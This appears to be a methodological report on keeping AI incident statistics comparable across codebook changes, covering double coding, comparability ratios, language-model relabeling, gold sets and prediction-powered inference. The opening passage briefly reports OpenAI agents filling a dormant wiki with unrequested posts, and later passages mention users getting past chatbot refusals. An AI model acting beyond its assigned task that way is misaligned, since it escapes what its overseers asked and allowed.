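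Other events don't fit any official category. In one case, OpenAI's agents filled a dormant wiki with posts. The Next Web observes that this doesn't fit cleanly into the EU code, which has no obvious place for misaligned behavior that causes neither a security incident nor measurable harm. OpenAI's framework can cover such cases. Any employee may flag one, and an employee who is overruled can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI also favors publishing when it isn't sure how much an incident matters. These policies should reveal more early warnings, but the number of incidents counted will depend partly on how willing employees are to speak up.

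## Ways to keep a series comparable when categories change

Developers sometimes have to change their categories because new harms appear and old definitions turn out to be vague. They can keep such a change from looking like a change in behavior. Some methods for this need only good records, while others require people to reread hundreds of conversations.

### Numbered codebooks and marked breaks

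The easiest method is to number and date every version of the codebook, store the version with each label, and mark on every chart where the version changed. Dobi and colleagues do much of this at Pinterest. For each daily run, they store the sampled posts, the model's answers, and the versions of the policy, prompt and model used, so anyone who doubts a published figure can look up the rules behind it.

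Category codes also need to keep the same meaning over time, which means never reusing them. Meta reused the code S10 in Llama Guard, changing it from self-harm to hate. The *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), which sets out what the AI Incident Database looks for in a new taxonomy, asks for unique identifiers and prefers lists whose owners will maintain them.

A marked break shows readers that two figures shouldn't be compared, but not how they differ. If a developer revises its codebook every month, its chart becomes a row of short, unconnected lines. It could limit changes to one or two releases a year, but would then have to use a codebook with known faults for months. Pinterest reduces this problem by separating measurement from enforcement. The labels it uses for statistics never trigger action against a post, so the company can tighten its enforcement thresholds without disturbing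 the series.

### Double coding 200 records

To connect the figures on either side of a break, a developer can label some records under both codebooks, as American statisticians did with death certificates. In the earlier example with three categories, a new codebook cut recorded toxicity from 770 incidents to 640, although the incidents themselves hadn't changed. Call the two months June and July. Reviewers draw 200 of June's 1,000 incidents at random and label them under the new codebook without seeing the old labels. If the sample mirrors the month exactly, they get this:

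| Old label | New: toxicity | New: manipulation | New: evasion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 128 | 18 | 8 | 154 |
| Manipulation | 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Policy evasion | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 128 | 54 | 18 | 200 |

The comparability ratio for toxicity is 128 ÷ 154, or 0.83. Multiplying June's 770 by the unrounded ratio gives 640, the same as July, so the false 17% fall disappears.

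The uncertainty of the ratio depends on how many records changed category. The standard error of its logarithm is approximately

√[(records moved in + records moved out) ÷ (old count × new count)]

Here that is √[26 ÷ (154 × 128)], or 0.036, which gives a 95% interval for the ratio of 0.77 to 0.89. The interval is slightly too wide for June itself, because the sample covers a fifth of the month. June's adjusted count could be anywhere from 596 to 687, so toxicity could have risen or fallen by as much as 7% in July. A sample of 200 records is therefore enough to show that a 17% fall is false, but not to detect a real change of 5%. Halving the interval would take 800 records. At five minutes each, those would take about 67 hours to read, compared with 17 hours for 200.

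The ratio can also be wrong for months with a different mix of harms. Suppose January had 700 incidents of toxicity, 100 of manipulation and 50 of policy evasion. The toxicity count would have been 765 under the old codebook and 715 under the new one.

| Month | Codebook in use | Recorded toxicity | Adjusted with June's ratio | Count under the new codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Old | 765 | 636 | 715 |
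| June | Old | 770 | 640 | 640 |
| July | New | 640 | 640 | 640 |

The adjusted series is almost flat, but the new codebook would have shown a fall of about 10% between January and June. That fall did not appear under the old codebook because manipulation was rising and reviewers labeled much of it as toxicity. A developer that has kept its logs can avoid this error by double coding a sample from several earlier months and calculating a ratio for each month.

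### Finding enough cases of a rare harm

The same 200 records give a much less precise estimate for policy evasion. The count rises from 10 under the old codebook to 18 under the new one, a ratio of 1.8 with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 2.7. June's 50 recorded cases could therefore correspond to anything from 60 to 136 under the new codebook, so July's 90 could be anything from a fall of a third to a rise of a half. Matching the precision of the toxicity ratio would take nearly 7,000 randomly chosen records. For a harm found in one record in a thousand, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no cases.

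Hate crimes make up only about 0.4% of Swedish police reports, and the statistics on them have a break in series. Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025) describe the change in *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*. Until 2019, experts read half of the reports that contained certain keywords. Since 2020, they have read the reports that police officers flag as possible hate crimes. Officers flagged 6,300 reports in 2020 and 4,800 in 2022, and the experts confirmed a little over half in both years. Confirmed cases therefore fell by about a fifth, but this could mean fewer hate crimes or less flagging, because nobody knew how many cases officers had missed among roughly 1.5 million reports a year.

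Waldetoft and colleagues instead train a classifier on past decisions and use its scores to choose which reports experts should read. Reports with higher scores are more likely to be selected. To correct for this, the calculation counts a selected report as 10 reports if it had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, and as 1,000 if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance. The classifier only affects which reports experts read, so its mistakes don't bias the total. They conclude that the method can be very efficient where labeled training data already exists.

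Pinterest's version gives each post a chance of selection proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score. With the same number of labels, this found 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as sampling by views alone. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores much worse in a simulation, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but its confidence interval widened by 63%. Relying too heavily on the scores also made the estimate less precise. Raising them to the fourth power made the interval nearly three times as wide as using them unchanged, because a few posts that were unlikely to be selected then carried very large weights. Unfamiliar kinds of harm are especially likely to get low scores, so the method is weakest for them.

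### Relabeling the AI Incident Database

A developer or database operator that can relabel all its old records under the new rules doesn't need a ratio. Language models have made this practical. In April 2025 Simon Mylius described a language-model tool for labeling incidents on the AI Incident Database's blog, and it now supplies the labels for MIT's AI Incident Tracker. His main reason for building it was the growing number of incidents, but he also wanted to apply new taxonomies to old records and combine datasets whose labels didn't match.

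The tool made two requests per incident to the latest version of Claude Sonnet, one to classify the incident and one to rate its severity. For the severity rating, the model saw only a list of the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings. The tool also stored a short justification for every decision, so people could trace a mistake to its cause. But always using the latest version is risky for a time series, because if the tool labels only new incidents after an upgrade, old and new incidents will have labels from different models.

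Early spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and a few differed by much more. The tracker's current scale has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, so two points is half its range. Differences were more common for harms that depend on interpretation than for measurable harms. Mylius advised treating trends in the data as illustrative until a further study was done.

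The MIT AI Risk Repository's page on harm categories now makes the stronger claim that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. It refers to a forthcoming article that doesn't seem to have been published yet. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's main page for the tracker, *How is AI harming us?*, still describes a systematic validation study as unfinished.

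In a pilot study that the MIT AI Risk Initiative published in June 2026, two experts and eight language models classified the same 10 incidents. The experts' agreement with each other on severity was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.31, so a model could match it and still be unreliable. On the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, four of the models agreed with the experts' consensus less than chance would predict. After the team rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the experts on all five classifications.

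That result is encouraging but probably too favorable, because the team improved the instructions using the same 10 incidents it tested them on. For most of the classifications, changing one label moves the score by 10 percentage points. The pilot also covered only the original 10 kinds of harm, not the three that MIT added later. MIT plans a larger study that holds back some incidents for testing, and then intends to relabel the whole database.

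For now, the labels are more useful for finding incidents and describing broad patterns than for measuring small changes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about its own labels for incidents where people had relied too much on AI. On 100 incidents, agreement between the models' labels and one human coder's had a kappa of 0.53. The paper considers this good enough to describe trends, but calls for more human raters and a larger sample before testing for a change at a particular date.

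Even a perfect model can't recover facts that nobody recorded. A news story about a scam may not mention how the scammer got past the chatbot's refusal, so a model can't reliably apply new rules about policy evasion to it. Developers with full conversation logs are more likely to have such details, although keeping logs for years reduces users' privacy.

### Separate fields for each part of an incident

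Some relabeling errors come from the list of categories rather than the model. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the entries in MIT's risk repository into seven domains. Its labels matched the repository's 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches involved malicious use, misinformation or system failures, and on closer inspection they weren't clearly mistakes. One entry describes how AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The model labeled it misinformation, while its label in the repository is discrimination and toxicity.

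A record with several fields avoids that choice. For the man who posed as a counsellor, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | Insults |
| Mechanism | Guilt, used to get money |
| Conduct | False job title, given to get past a refusal |
| Outcome | Unknown, unless the former partner reports a payment |

Suppose a month has 60 incidents that are only abusive, 15 that are only manipulative, and 25 that are both. If reviewers must choose one label and give priority to content, they record 85 cases of toxicity and 15 of manipulation. If a new codebook gives priority to the mechanism, they record 60 cases of toxicity and 40 of manipulation. If reviewers record content and mechanism in separate fields, the developer counts 85 abusive incidents and 40 manipulative ones under either codebook, and can reproduce both single-label charts from the same records.

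Separate fields take longer to fill in and give reviewers more to disagree about. Researchers often measure agreement on several labels with the Jaccard index, the number of labels two reviewers share divided by the number that either one used. If one reviewer marks abuse and manipulation and another marks manipulation and evasion, the index is one third. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used this index on 300 records of how people and institutions responded to AI incidents, with up to five labels each. A language model agreed with each of two annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. That supports using a model for the first pass, but it doesn't show which labels were right.

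An empty field can also mislead. A developer rarely learns what a user did with a chatbot's answer, so most entries for outcome will be missing, and an analyst who reads them as "no harm" will undercount harm. Sidhu and colleagues describe a taxonomy of technical causes in the AI Incident Database that handles uncertainty by marking each label as "known" or "potential".

### A fixed gold set

A codebook can stay the same while the classifier that applies it changes. A developer can check how an upgrade affects the labels by running the old and new versions on a fixed gold set before switching. Pinterest requires each new measurement to meet a minimum standard on posts that experts have labeled. Dobi and colleagues consider a gold-set check at every model update "non-negotiable" because the models they tested differed widely in recall.

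A small gold set can miss a serious change. In the chatbot example, a drop in specificity created a false 53% rise. In a gold set with 2,000 harmless conversations, the same drop would produce about four false flags instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A fixed set also becomes less representative as people adopt new slang and new tricks. Pinterest refreshes its sets for this reason, but scores on a new set are comparable with earlier scores only if the developer also runs the old classifier on the new set. A developer could keep part of the set frozen and replace the rest every year. It should avoid adjusting its prompts to the frozen part, or the scores will improve more than the labelling of real conversations does.

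Gold sets don't always transfer from one chatbot to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested how well language models judged exam answers from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. One judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 on biology questions was 0.18 for Gemma's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. When the paper corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, one comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. A developer that releases a new chatbot therefore needs to add some of its conversations to the gold set before comparing it with the old one.

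### Correcting a count with a random audit

Instead of assuming that old error rates still hold, a developer can measure the error afresh each month. People label a random sample of the month's conversations, and the classifier labels all of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two. For a simple share, the formula is

corrected share = share flagged in all conversations − (share flagged in the sample − true share in the sample)

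The part in brackets is the **rectifier**, which measures how far off the classifier is. Suppose a classifier flags 12% of 100,000 conversations as manipulation. Auditors read a random sample of 1,000 and find that 95 are manipulative. The classifier flagged 125 of the same 1,000, with 45 false alarms and 15 missed cases. The rectifier is 12.5% − 9.5%, or 3 percentage points, and subtracting it from 12% gives a corrected share of 9%.

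The 95% interval is about 1.5 points either side of the estimate, compared with 1.8 if the developer had used only the auditors' 1,000 labels. The auditors would have had to read about 430 more conversations to get the same improvement. The gain is modest because this classifier makes many mistakes. With a perfect classifier, almost all the remaining uncertainty would come from chance variation among the 100,000 conversations.

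This method suits changing categories well. As long as the auditors keep using the same codebook, the developer can replace the classifier at any time, and the correction accounts for the difference. If the codebook changes, the auditors can label one month's sample under both versions and produce a corrected figure for each. The method also works when the classifier flags nothing, as happened in *Catching One in Five*, where the Rogan–Gladen formula failed. The classifier then contributes zero, and the estimate is the share that people found.

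The interval is valid no matter how bad the classifier is, as long as the audited records are a random sample of the records being counted. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) compared the method with an earlier alternative and found that the method's error rates and intervals were valid, while the alternative needed very strong assumptions. The interval may not be valid if the audited records are a convenience sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used 164 audited pairs of review comments to correct labels on 65,704 pairs. None of the audited pairs had two human-written comments, so the correction depends on the assumption that the judge made errors at the same rate on those pairs, which the paper describes as plausible but untested. The OWASP researchers had a similar gap because nobody had audited the labels on their AIAAIC records.

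A later version, PPI++, gives the classifier's labels less weight when they are less informative. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the classifier's labels account for. In the manipulation example R² is about 0.49, so about 500 audited conversations would be enough instead of 1,000.

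PPI++ can still do worse than human labels alone, because it estimates the right weight from the same small sample. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ does better only if the correlation between the classifier's labels and the true ones exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is about 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.03 with 1,000. They also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the result tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the sample in two avoids this.

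*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* applied PPI++ to simulated comparisons between two models. The resulting intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should, even when the judge treated the models differently. However, the method requires separate human labels for each model. At five minutes per conversation, auditing 1,000 conversations a month takes about 83 hours. A random audit also finds few cases of a rare harm. In the chatbot example, 1,000 conversations would contain one toxic conversation on average, so the developer would need to use risk scores to choose the sample, as in the Swedish study.

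### One list for the whole industry, or many

All these methods help an organization compare its own figures over time. To compare companies, someone also has to relate their categories to one another, which would be simplest if every company used the same list.

Rao and colleagues applied the same categories to risks that developers mention in their models' documentation, risks that researchers describe, and real incidents from the AI Incident Database. The shared categories made it possible to compare the three sources. Malicious use and misinformation accounted for the largest share of incidents, but developers and researchers both gave them little attention. The exact shares are less certain than this overall contrast, because the result depends on categories that GPT-4o did not reliably separate in the test on MIT's repository.

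A single list could also make bad categories harder to change. MIT's original 10 kinds of harm didn't include psychological harm, but MIT could add it on its own. If the whole industry had adopted the list as a standard, companies might have spent years filing chatbot users' breakdowns under other headings while a committee debated the change. A shared list would also fit some companies badly, since an image generator and a coding agent cause different kinds of harm. Companies would need a shared codebook as well as shared names, because a short definition alone didn't improve agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

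Sidhu and colleagues are more worried about conflicting legal definitions of an incident than about having several taxonomies. Legal definitions determine what a company must report, so someone will eventually have to reconcile them. Taxonomies can stay separate, although the AI Incident Database has a policy of preferring those that map onto the other major taxonomies.

A common reporting format is more modest than a common taxonomy, since it specifies what every report should contain but can leave some of the classification to others. Sidhu and colleagues compare three such formats, including the OECD's 2025 format, which has 29 criteria.

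| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Open questions first, with the root cause left to the final report | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error | Detailed categories from the start |
| AI system | Product identifiers and version numbers | How people use it, how autonomous it is, and whether several systems interact | Technical documentation |
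| Harm | Mainly to users | To a wider range of groups, such as children and businesses | Also how often it occurs and whether anyone can remedy it |

The Commission's approach to causes seems safer for a first report. Anthropic changed its explanation of its cybersecurity incidents within six weeks, and a form that required a category on the first day would have recorded the old explanation. The Commission's instructions on dates need more work. It asks when an incident ended but doesn't define whether that means when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped, so two companies could both follow the instructions and give different dates for the same event.

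*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* combines the two approaches. It proposes one set of fields for all AI incidents, with separate entries for cause, severity and eight kinds of harm. It also proposes a specialized taxonomy for telecommunications and energy, because a general one may miss what matters in those sectors.

Companies could also agree on a few precise questions instead of a full list of categories. The SORT framework in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for such questions. Companies with different taxonomies could answer the same question, as long as each kept its measurement method fixed between periods.

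The best arrangement is probably a common format, a few shared questions, and categories that each company can revise for itself. Companies could also label the same few hundred invented or anonymized conversations under their own codebooks and publish the results. Outsiders could then see, for example, that one company files under harassment what another splits between harassment and fraud, and estimate how much of the difference between their charts comes from the labels. The set would need regular additions, because this year's conversations won't include harms discovered next year. Each company could also report the share of its incidents filed under "other", since a sudden rise would be an early sign that its categories no longer fit.
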